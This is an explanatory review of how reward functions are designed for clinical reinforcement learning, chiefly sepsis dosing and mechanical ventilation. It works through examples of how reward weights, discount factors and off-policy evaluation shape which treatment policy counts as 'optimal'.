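# Reward Design in Clinical Reinforcement Learning: Whose Notion of an Optimal Treatment Counts

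## What a treatment-recommending system learns and where its goal comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number, called the reward, and it searches for the rule that maximizes the long-run total. The method became famous through board games and video games, where the score supplies the reward. Researchers have since applied it to hospital records, hoping to find which sequence of treatments serves patients best. Hospital records contain no score, so somebody must decide what counts as a good result and put numbers on it. The treatments the program recommends depend on those numbers.

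Statisticians study the same problem under the name dynamic treatment regimes, which are sequences of treatment rules that adapt to how the patient responds. *Medical Knowledge Integration into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh, Savy and colleagues, 2024) shows how the parts of a regime correspond to those of reinforcement learning.

### The sepsis dosing task

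Much of the research in intensive care concerns a single task, dosing two treatments for sepsis. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* cites an estimate of 48.9 million cases and 11.0 million deaths worldwide in 2017. Clinicians support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and, where fluids are not enough, with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can collect in the tissues and harm the organs. The current international guidelines, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), contain 129 statements, but the right balance between the two treatments has long been in dispute, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes.

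In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues set up the task in a way that most later studies have copied. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, they trained a system called the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Boston. They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks covering up to 72 hours, giving at most 18 decisions per patient.

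The *state* describes the patient at one moment. Komorowski and colleagues used 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and demographics, to sort the four-hour blocks into 750 clusters of similar patients. Each cluster is a state, and two more states stand for death and discharge.

The *action* is the treatment during a block. With five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor there are 25 possible actions. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use dose boundaries that come to the following for a four-hour block:

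| Level | Intravenous fluids (mL in four hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

The original AI Clinician had different boundaries. Its designers divided the non-zero doses in the records into four equal-sized groups, so their top level of fluid began at about 530 mL.

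A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment for each patient state. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a clinical protocol that can take in more detail about the individual patient. Clinicians have a policy too, in the sense that the records show how often they chose each action in each state. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians give neither treatment about 25% of the time and withhold vasopressors about 85% of the time.

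These choices affect which treatments the system recommends. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a sepsis policy from 100 clusters, then repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Sun and Tang found that nearly all earlier sepsis studies had also taken the four-hour block from the AI Clinician. When they compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours, the one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall in one of their two training set-ups. *medR* (2026) keeps the 25 actions but uses one-hour blocks.

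### What "optimal" means

The *reward* in the AI Clinician is zero until the end of the patient's course, then +100 for survival or −100 for death. This is a terminal reward, the simplest kind. The *total reward* adds up everything from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Komorowski and colleagues set it at 0.99, so that a late death would weigh nearly as much as an early one. Survival at the end of an 18-step course is then worth about 84 points when valued at the first step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a value Gottesman and colleagues used, it is worth about 42. The penalty for a late death shrinks in the same proportion, so choosing $\gamma$ involves a judgement about how much it matters to postpone a death.

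A *Q-value*, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ now and following the policy afterwards. If the policy afterwards is the best possible one, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr]$$

$P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the patient moves to state $s'$ after the treatment, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. As an invented example, suppose that raising the vasopressor dose leads with probability 0.6 to a state whose best available treatment has a Q-value of 80, and with probability 0.4 to one where the best is 20, with no reward for the step itself. The Q-value of raising the dose is then 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20), or about 55. If leaving the dose alone gives even odds of the same two states, its Q-value is 49.5. The optimal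 policy takes the treatment with the highest Q-value in every state, so here it raises the dose.

So a policy is "optimal" if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, whatever state the patient starts in. Which policy is optimal depends on the chosen states and actions, the transition probabilities and $R$. This definition also relies on the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything in the patient's past that is relevant to the future. Yazzourh and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic in healthcare. Because $R$ is an input to the equation, solving the equation gives the best policy for whatever reward was chosen, even a poor one.

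### Learning and testing on past records

Medical applications rely mainly on offline learning, in which a program learns a policy from past records without trying new treatments on anybody. A program can learn a game by losing many times, but trying random vasopressor doses on patients could kill them. The AI Clinician's designers counted how often each treatment had led from one state to another, used the counts to estimate transition probabilities, and solved for the best policy. Another common approach, which Yazzourh and colleagues describe, starts at the last decision and works backwards, estimating at each step how good a treatment is if the best treatments follow it.

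Testing has the same constraint. Off-policy evaluation estimates from past records how well a policy would have done had clinicians followed it. The standard technique, importance sampling, keeps the outcomes that patients really had but lets some patients count for more than others:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i G_i$$

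For patient $i$ at step $t$, the numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians would. If clinicians chose a certain dose in 20% of such cases and the new policy would choose it in 60%, that step triples the patient's weight. The product of these ratios over all steps is the weight $w_i$, and $\hat V$ is the estimated value of the new policy.

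Because each patient's weight is a product over all the steps, a policy that always picks one treatment gives weight zero to every patient whose clinicians departed from it even once, and over 18 steps that is nearly everybody. Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the test so that it chose its recommended action 99% of the time and other actions the remaining 1%. They also divided by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Sun and Tang report an effective sample size alongside such estimates, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, to show how many patients effectively contribute to the estimate. If one patient in 1,000 has a weight of 100 and all the others 0.1, the effective sample size is about four.

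On a separate set of 79,073 admissions, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to 100. Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's designers, give reason for caution about such figures. On their version of the task, the learned policy scored higher than the physicians with an estimator that relied on a model of the patients, but the advantage disappeared with one that did not. Whatever the estimator, these values are also in units of the reward, which does not refer to organ support, so a policy that saved the same lives with twice as much time on organ support would score no worse.

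Off-policy evaluation is also a causal claim about what would have happened under different treatment. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) lists the assumptions that such claims need. Positivity means that patients in each state had some chance of receiving each treatment under comparison. Where positivity failed, Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which hardly any had received, looked better by default. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one the patient would have had if the policy had assigned the same treatment.

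The hardest assumption to defend is exchangeability, or no unmeasured confounding, which means that once the recorded state is taken into account, nothing else influenced both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. Sicker patients get more drugs and die more often, so if the record misses part of what made them look sick to the doctor, the drugs seem more harmful than they are. As Gottesman and colleagues stress, no statistical test on the data can prove that it includes all confounders, so the case has to rest on clinical knowledge. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) gives the example of a simulated sepsis experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who hid the patients' glucose and diabetes status from the learner. The simulator could compute what would have happened under the learned policy, which showed that off-policy evaluation had rated the policy too highly.

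Spear and colleagues tested the real sepsis records with a check that is routine in causal inference but rare in this field. If the recorded state explains the clinicians' choices, then reweighting patients by the probability of the treatment they received should make the measurements of differently treated groups similar. With the full set of 25 actions, the groups still differed by more than the customary threshold, and on held-out patients the reweighting improved the balance only for the first two time points. They conclude that either there is hidden confounding or a faulty model, or the check itself is too noisy for treatment courses this long. Neither explanation gives much reason to trust the published policies. Trials that randomise patients again at each stage would address confounding by design, but Yazzourh and colleagues point out that they are costly and that few exist.

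### A choice that data cannot settle

Suppose all these difficulties were gone and the records gave exact answers. Take two invented treatment plans. Plan A gives 80% survival with a treatment burden of 0.7, and plan B gives 74% survival with a burden of 0.2. Treatment burden is what the treatment itself costs the patient in invasiveness, side effects and time on organ support, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the score of a plan be its survival minus $w$ times its burden:

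$$\text{A: } 0.80 - 0.7w \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.74 - 0.2w$$

The two plans are equal when 0.06 = 0.5$w$, or $w$ = 0.12. Plan A is optimal when $w$ is lower, and plan B when it is higher. For example, plan A leads by 0.765 to 0.730 at $w$ = 0.05, while plan B leads by 0.700 to 0.660 at $w$ = 0.20.

The weight $w$ is the chance of survival that someone would give up to go from the heaviest burden on the scale to none, so $w$ = 0.12 means giving up twelve percentage points. Better data can move the switching point (if plan A's survival turned out to be 78%, it would drop to 0.08), but no amount of data on survival and burden can show which side of it $w$ should be on. Rewarding survival alone does not avoid this choice, because leaving out burden sets $w$ to zero and selects plan A. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues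 (2025) name tolerability, ease of compliance, cost and quality of life as other things a treatment plan must account for, and warn that a system's output may match the aims of neither patients nor clinicians.

Several parties could set $w$, and the arithmetic is the same whichever of them does. In practice, the researcher who writes the code often sets it, if only by omission. The treating clinician could name a value, or an algorithm could infer one from the clinician's past decisions. The patient could also choose, since the patient bears both the burden and the risk of death, and two patients with identical records may want different plans. A hospital or payer may want the score to include costs as well. A lawmaker can forbid certain trade-offs for everyone.

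Medical judgement also enters through choices other than the reward. Yazzourh and colleagues start with the choice of variables, confounders and algorithm, which comes before any learning. The AI Clinician's designers, for example, left out patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, reasoning that clinicians were no longer trying to maximise survival and that the records would mislead the system. That is sensible for their purpose, but it removes the patients for whom someone had decided that survival was no longer the aim.

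Yazzourh and colleagues liken the reward to the primary outcome of a clinical trial. Studies that used the same database and the same 25 actions have rewarded 90-day survival, survival in hospital, or changes in severity scores and laboratory values. Expert knowledge can also change the Q-values directly. In a simulated study of kidney patients, Gaweda and colleagues lowered the Q-values of small doses whenever a patient had failed to respond, because experts knew that such patients need more. Other designs hand the decision to the clinician when the patient becomes critically ill. Some methods add a term to the objective that the program maximises, rewarding agreement with what clinicians usually do. The policy can also return several nearly equivalent treatments and let people choose between them.

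Some of these additions change the goal without changing the declared reward. Suppose $w$ is 0.3, so that plan B leads plan A by 0.68 to 0.59, and clinicians in the records nearly always chose plan A. A bonus of more than 0.09 for matching usual practice puts plan A ahead again, so whoever set the bonus has overruled whoever set $w$.

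## Rewards written by hand from clinical measurements

In most published systems, researchers write the reward themselves, sometimes with advice from clinicians. They take an outcome or a few measurements that hospitals already record and assign a number to each. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that such rewards capture only part of a patient's course, and that small design choices often lead to inconsistent policies.

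### Survival alone

The AI Clinician's reward from 2018 is the simplest of these. It gives $+R$ at the end for survival and $-R$ for death, with $R$ set at 100. When this is the whole reward, the size of $R$ does not affect which policy is optimal, because doubling $R$ doubles every Q-value and leaves their order unchanged. $R$ starts to matter when researchers add other terms, because it then sets how much survival counts relative to them.

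Designers also have to decide when to count survival. In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) used a reward based partly on survival for VentAI, a system that recommends ventilator settings. In MIMIC-III, they counted deaths within 90 days, which included 15.8% of patients. Only 11.1% died in hospital, so about three in ten of the patients who died within 90 days would have counted as successes if the reward had used in-hospital deaths. Their second database had no 90-day figures, so they used in-hospital deaths there.

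*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* makes a case for survival-only rewards because they are simple and there is less to get wrong. However, the program receives only one signal per patient, so it needs more data and its estimates are noisier. Such a reward also ignores length of stay and cost, and it treats all survivors alike, including those who leave hospital with severe complications.

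The ±100 reward also includes no penalty for anything that happens during treatment. Peine and colleagues show two patients who died. For one, VentAI would have changed the ventilator settings 25 times in 72 hours, compared with five changes by the clinicians. For the other, it would have made 23 changes, compared with 16. They present the more frequent changes as a strength, citing an animal study in which variable breathing volumes affected lung function. That may be right, but a ±100 reward distinguishes useful changes from needless ones only if the difference affects survival.

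The AI Clinician drew similar criticism. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, complained that such research had proceeded with little oversight, and set out to study the doses the system suggested for individual patients. A high average value does not show whether one patient's vasopressor dose would swing from one time block to the next. The following month the system's designers published *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), which gave further details of their method and explained that the work bridged two very different research communities. Other groups have since changed the designs by adding terms to the reward or limiting what the policy may recommend.

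### Organ failure, lactate and vital signs

One widely copied reward is older than the AI Clinician. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, wanted the program to receive a signal whenever a patient got better or worse. They used two measurements. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so the total runs from 0 to 24 and a higher score is worse. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. With $S$ for the SOFA score and $L$ for lactate, the intermediate reward is:

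$$r_t = C_0\,\mathbb{1}[S_{t+1} = S_t > 0] + C_1 (S_{t+1} - S_t) + C_2 \tanh(L_{t+1} - L_t)$$

The first term is a small penalty applied when the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very large change in lactate affects the reward only slightly more than a moderate one. The final term is +15 if the patient survives the intensive care stay and −15 if the patient dies. Raghu and colleagues kept the other terms small so that they would not outweigh it.

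*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives their weights as −0.025, −0.125 and −2. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a close relative of the formula, in which the first term charges for the SOFA score itself at every step. Its designers tried several settings and chose −0.1, −1 and −2, with ±25 at the end. The two sets of weights look similar until one works out what they charge for the same events:

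| Event | 2017 weights | 2022 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each point by which SOFA rises | −0.125 | −1 |
| Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| SOFA stays at 10 for one step | −0.025 | −1 |
| Difference between survival and death | 30 | 50 |

Few clinicians would say the 2017 and 2022 weights reflect the same view of sepsis. Under the 2017 weights, a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward as much as a SOFA rise of about twelve points, which is half the scale. Under the 2022 weights, it lowers the reward as much as a SOFA rise of one and a half points.

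The tanh can also penalize a patient whose lactate ends where it started. If lactate climbs by 1 mmol/L in each of four blocks and then falls by 4 in the fifth, the patient loses about 4.1 points, because the single large fall adds fewer points than the four small rises subtract. The shaping theorem, which the next section explains, gives a form for added reward terms that guarantees they leave the best policy unchanged, but the terms here do not have that form.

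Tan and colleagues describe a later version that replaces the first term with $c_0 \tanh(n)$, where $n$ is the number of organ systems with any failure. Choosing tanh amounts to a medical judgement, because its value is 0.76 for one failing organ system, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. The first failure therefore accounts for most of the penalty, and the third adds almost nothing.

SOFA also measures part of the treatment. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose. In the original score, low blood pressure without drugs counts as one point and a high dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, as four. A doctor who starts a patient with low blood pressure on a high dose therefore immediately raises the SOFA score by three points, before the drug has had time to help or harm.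 Some people might want a penalty for vasopressors because they are a burden on the patient, but here the penalty comes from a scoring rule designed for another purpose. The benchmark's environment, MedGym, still uses a SOFA reward because the score summarises several organs and gives more information about each step than a final outcome does.

A policy that Raghu's group trained with a SOFA-based reward in 2017 recommended lower doses of both treatments for severely ill patients. The group attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data. As the previous section explained, records with hardly any untreated severe cases can produce this result on their own. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recounts that Gottesman and colleagues also attributed it to the reward, which penalized aggressively treated patients for their high SOFA scores. In 2018 Raghu's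 group used a similar reward but kept the learned policy close to what clinicians did.

Another reward that Tan and colleagues describe uses the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which combines abnormal vital signs into one measure of risk. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it enters with a minus sign at every step, and the last step, $T$, adds a reward for survival or death:

$$r_t = -\text{NEWS2}_t + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r_{\text{outcome}}$$

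The reward now penalizes every block that a patient spends ill, so it depends on how long the illness lasts as well as how severe it is. For patients who will die whatever clinicians do, this can give an earlier death a higher total reward. If such a patient's score stays at 0.6 and the discount factor is the usual 0.99, living until the eighteenth block instead of the sixth adds about 6.4 points of penalties, while postponing a death penalty of $R$ reduces it by only about 0.108$R$. The earlier death gets the higher total unless $R$ is above about 59, so it would with the ±15 of the SOFA reward.

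Tan and colleagues compared these rewards on intensive care records from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They added up each patient's rewards and compared the totals with the number of days in the first week that the patient was alive and free of organ support. The correlation was 0.38 for survival alone, 0.30 for the SOFA-lactate reward and 0.22 for NEWS2. The extra measurements were meant to capture more about recovery, but the rewards that used them tracked this outcome less closely. The group also trained policies with one algorithm and identical settings. The survival and SOFA-lactate policies were about equally well aligned with survival, in that patients died more often when their clinicians had departed further from either policy. These are associations in past records, so they cannot show how either policy would affect patients.

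### Time on the ventilator

Rewards for ventilated patients have to deal with length of treatment more directly, since each extra day on the machine brings risks of infection and lung injury. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a policy to decide every ten minutes whether a patient should be on the ventilator and how much sedation to give. One part of their reward concerns vital signs. A constant $C_1$ sets the value of keeping them within their normal ranges, and $C_2$ the charge when one of them jumps by more than 20% between steps. The rest concerns the ventilator:

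$$r^{\text{vent}} = \begin{cases} C_3 - C_5 n & \text{the patient comes off the ventilator} \\ C_4 - C_5 n & \text{the patient stays off} \\ C_6 & \text{the patient stays on} \\ -C_7 & \text{the patient goes back on} \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of criteria for safe removal that the patient fails to meet. One criterion is an oxygen saturation of at least 88%. The criteria came from clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, so the definition of success depends partly on one hospital's protocol. Prasad and colleagues describe more time on the ventilator as a penalty, which makes $C_6$ negative.

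This reward does not include death. The group excluded patients who died in hospital, reasoning that their deaths were mostly due to factors other than weaning. They defined failure as prolonged ventilation, an unsuccessful breathing trial or a return to the ventilator. This avoids penalizing the weaning policy for deaths it could not have prevented, but the training data then include no cases where coming off the ventilator too early contributed to a death.

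Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made survival the main goal again. Their system, DeepVent, receives +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. At each earlier step it receives the change in APACHE II, another severity score, divided by the score's full range. Before using the score, they removed two components, breathing rate and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Rewarding normal values for these would have discouraged clinicians' usual response to low blood oxygen, which is to give more oxygen. The vasopressor part of SOFA calls for the same kind of correction. They also dropped a blood measurement that was missing too often, so gaps in the records also affected how severity was defined.

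The added term raised DeepVent's estimated value from 0.729 to 0.743, against 0.502 for the physicians. Kondrup and colleagues calculated all three values from survival alone, so the comparison is fair, and the gain from the extra term is small. Their discount factor of 0.75, a less visible choice that came from a search over training settings, may have mattered more. Over 18 four-hour blocks, it shrinks the difference in reward between survival and death to about 0.015 at the first block. A one-point change in their shortened APACHE II score, which has a range in the forties, changes the reward by about 0.02 immediately. For the earliest decisions, a reward meant to put 90-day survival first therefore gives more weight to one point on a severity score than to survival itself.

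Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, argue that death is a poor measure of ventilation, because so much else influences it. Working with clinicians, they built their reward around ventilator-free days, an outcome that large trials already use. It counts the days in the first month that a patient spends alive and off the machine:

$$r_t = r_{\text{range}} - 1 + w\,\frac{\text{VFD}}{D_{\max}}$$

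$D_{\max}$ is usually 28 or 30 days, and $w$ is a weight. The $-1$ is a penalty for each hour on the ventilator. The range term, between 0 and 1, is the weighted share of seven measurements that are within safe limits. Three of the seven measure oxygen in the blood and carry half the total weight. Two of those three have an upper limit of 96%, so neither adds to the reward at a saturation of 98%. This limit builds in the view that too much oxygen does harm.

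Yousuf and colleagues handle deaths less conventionally. They count the days between a patient coming off the ventilator and dying, whereas some definitions give zero ventilator-free days to anyone who dies within the month. Their method is meant to separate these patients from those who die while still on the ventilator. On the 28-day count, a patient who comes off on day 5 and dies on day 25 gets 20 days, while one who needs the ventilator for 20 days and then recovers gets eight.

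The reward also has no separate penalty for death, which matters because it deducts points for each hour on the ventilator. Under the published formula, a patient who dies after four hours on the ventilator scores −4 at worst, while the estimated average for the clinicians' actual treatment is −8.83. If the evaluation used the formula as printed, it wrongly ranks a very early death above the average patient's care. A policy trained on past records has little opportunity to exploit this error, since clinicians rarely chose settings that would kill a patient within four hours.

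When Yousuf and colleagues combined the safe-range term with ±100 for survival or death, the resulting Q-values had almost no correlation with the safe-range term (0.04). When they combined it with ventilator-free days instead, the correlation was 0.37. They took this as evidence that the larger term had outweighed the smaller one, and so avoided a large death penalty. Raghu and colleagues had wanted the final outcome to dominate, so the two groups disagree about what a good balance looks like. The correlation can't show which group is right, because it only measures how closely the Q-values track a term that the designers chose to include. With either reward, the Q-values had a correlation of −0.33 with time on the ventilator, so both rewards equally favoured shorter ventilation, which was the primary aim of Yousuf and colleagues.

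### How much the weights change the policy

Prasad and colleagues acknowledged that their method showed "considerable sensitivity" to the relative weights. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a later experiment by Yu and colleagues that illustrates the extent of this sensitivity. Using a reward with the same kind of seven constants, they trained one policy with equal weights and three with random weights. The equal-weight policy agreed with clinicians on 99.7% of ventilator decisions and 53.5% of sedation doses, and the policies with random weights agreed much less often. The ventilator figure makes the equal-weight policy look somewhat better than it is, since patients rarely go on or off a ventilator and a policy that changes nothing would nearly always agree.

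Lu, Shahn and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis in 2020 of a deep Q-network (a common type of neural network for estimating Q-values) for sepsis treatment. Later researchers cite it for the finding that small changes in the reward can greatly change the policy. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined more than 17,000 evaluation experiments and found that performance varied with the evaluation metric and with how researchers had set up the problem.

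Policies trained on different rewards are hard to compare, because off-policy evaluation needs a reward to score them with, and whichever reward the researcher picks favors the policy trained on it. Tan and colleagues call such comparisons ill-posed for this reason. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested each policy by scoring it under reward weightings it had not trained on.

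The patients had severe COVID-19 and were on ventilators in Dutch intensive care units. The study used 1,118 admissions from a database covering 25 units, lasting 12.8 days on average, and kept 30% for testing. Each hour the policy chose two settings, the share of oxygen in the air and the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. There is no consensus on the best values for either.

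The intermediate reward tracked changes in two measures of how well the lungs exchanged gases. The terminal reward combined death, length of stay in intensive care and where the patient went after hospital. Roggeveen and colleagues would have preferred to measure quality of life, but they had no data from after discharge, so they used length of stay as a proxy. They trained models under six weightings of the two rewards, with factors of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

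They trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each. One always chose the treatment with the highest Q-value. The other could change each setting by only one level at a time and could recommend stopping ventilation only from certain settings. For a patient who was not on the ventilator, it could choose any setting. The group introduced the one-level limit because a sudden large change can harm an unstable patient. They acknowledge that it also prevents the policy from ordering a big increase at once, as a clinician can, when a patient deteriorates quickly.

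Of the resulting 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in a first evaluation. The group then scored these under the other five weightings, and 9,635 (56%) passed. The remaining 44% had done well only under certain weights.

Some of those failures may not be due to the reward. The test set held about 335 admissions, and anyone who picks the best of 138,240 policies on so few patients will pick some that scored well by chance. Roggeveen and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible explanation. Either way, a good score under a single reward gives a hospital weak evidence that a policy is good.

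Passing the test is also limited evidence for a policy. One model performed well under all six weightings but still had a marked bias against a particular combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure, which the group found only by looking at its Q-values. The weightings also changed only the balance between the intermediate and terminal parts of the reward. Length of stay kept the same weight relative to death in all six, so a policy could pass every round while relying on a trade-off between the two that patients would reject.

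### Whether a visible reward is easier to challenge

People usually defend hand-written rewards by saying that anybody can read them and object. A recent system for matching donor livers to patients is a good example. In *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026) give +1 for a successful transplant, −1 when a patient dies on the waiting list or becomes too sick for surgery, and −4 when a transplant fails within a year. They explain that a failed graft in effect loses at least two lives, because another patient could have had the organ.

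Leaving aside the smaller rewards for waiting, a reader can work out what this implies for a patient who will certainly die without a transplant. If the chance of success is $p$, the transplant is the better choice when

$$p - 4(1 - p) > -1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.6$$

So the reward favours letting this patient die on the waiting list even if the operation has a 55% chance of success. Melehy and colleagues also tried penalties of −2 and −8, which would put the threshold for transplanting at 33% and 78%. Counting two lives at −1 each would suggest −2, so the stated reason does not by itself justify −4, which was chosen through a search for the best-performing settings. Most patients are well above the threshold, since only 7% of transplants in the data failed within a year, but for the sickest candidates the penalty could decide who gets a liver. A transplant surgeon or a patient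 group could dispute the figure without understanding neural networks.

Readers can also catch mistakes in a reward that is written out. The DeepVent paper gives the intermediate reward as the new APACHE II score minus the old one. A higher score means a sicker patient, so the formula as printed rewards the system when patients get worse, which is the opposite of the intended effect. In the 2022 sepsis paper, the printed lactate term subtracts the new value from itself, so it is always zero. These may be typesetting errors that are not in the code, but a reader can find them in minutes and ask about them.

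The defence is weaker where researchers publish only part of the reward. Prasad and colleagues print their formula without the values of its seven constants, although their policy was very sensitive to them. Even a complete formula can mislead, because its effect depends on the discount factor, the length of a step and the treatments in the records. A reader could not tell from DeepVent's ±1 how little survival counts in the first few hours. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out that even designers who know exactly what they want cannot always tell whether a given reward will produce it.

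Clinicians can debate a threshold such as 60% far more easily than a coefficient of −4, and researchers could publish such figures with little effort. A short table of the reward's penalties for a day on the ventilator, a failing organ and a death would let clinicians see the trade-offs before anyone trains a policy.

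## Delayed effects and reward shaping

When a clinician changes a vasopressor dose, the patient may die or recover days later, after dozens of other decisions. Working out which decisions contributed to the result is the *credit-assignment problem*. In cancer care the wait can last years. In *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021) describe treatment as a long series of choices that depend on how the tumour responds and how well the patient tolerates the drugs. Several of the studies they review give a reward for reducing tumour size, which doctors can measure well before they know how long the patient will live.

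The Bellman equation can in principle handle delayed effects by passing the value of a late recovery back step by step to the first dose, but the program has to estimate that value from records, where the effect of one dose is small compared with everything else that affects survival. If one choice raised survival from 80% to 82%, a conventional clinical trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sepsis data in *medR* cover 7,501 patients in total, spread over 25 actions and many states.

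Luck makes it even harder to judge a treatment by its outcome. *medR* points out that a robust patient may survive poor care, and a very sick one may die despite the best care. A reward based only on the outcome then reinforces the poor care and penalizes the good care. These errors average out over enough comparable patients, provided the record also includes the reasons clinicians treated them differently.

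### Drugs that act late and last long

Some of the delay comes from the drugs. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the time before a drug starts to work from how long its effect lasts. Both break the Markov assumption. Two people with diabetes may both have a blood glucose of 160 mg/dL, even though only one of them injected insulin an hour ago. If the state contains only the glucose reading, the program treats them alike, and a dose that suits one could be dangerous for the other.

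Their remedy is to add to the state an estimate of how much drug is still active, which they call the *effective action*:

$$e_t = \lambda e_{t-1} + a_{t-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

Here $a$ is the dose and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effect that carries over from one step to the next. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a single dose of 4 units counts as 4 at the next step, then 2, then 1. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which adopts this method, notes that $\lambda$ has to suit the drug and the patient's metabolism. Choosing $\lambda$ requires knowledge of pharmacology but not a judgment about which outcomes are worth having.

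Basu and colleagues tested the idea on one virtual adult from a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Their reward added 10 points for each step with glucose between 100 and 150 and subtracted 1 point for most readings outside that range. If glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200, the run ended with a 100-point penalty. The reward also penalized large doses.

A standard deep Q-network given only the current glucose did little better than a fixed dosing rule. During training it overdosed to bring high glucose down quickly, and the runs ended in hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). Its final policy gave the smallest available dose at every step. When the same algorithm also received the effective action, it learned when to withhold insulin, and none of its ten test runs ended in hypoglycaemia. A more complex network that tracked the last 15 doses earned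 about as much reward, but it took nearly three times as long to train and often overdosed after meals.

Basu and colleagues' method handles effects that last, but not the delay before they begin, and testing it on one simulated patient and one drug provides only weak evidence. Their reward also penalizes low and high glucose equally, although they write that low glucose is more deadly. A better record of past doses cannot correct this because the error is in the reward.

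### How much later health counts

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99, the most common choice, a reward loses half its weight in 69 steps. That is eleven and a half days with the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks, but less than three days with the one-hour blocks of *medR*, which also uses 0.99. A designer who moves from four-hour to one-hour blocks would have to raise $\gamma$ to about 0.9975 to keep the same discount rate per hour.

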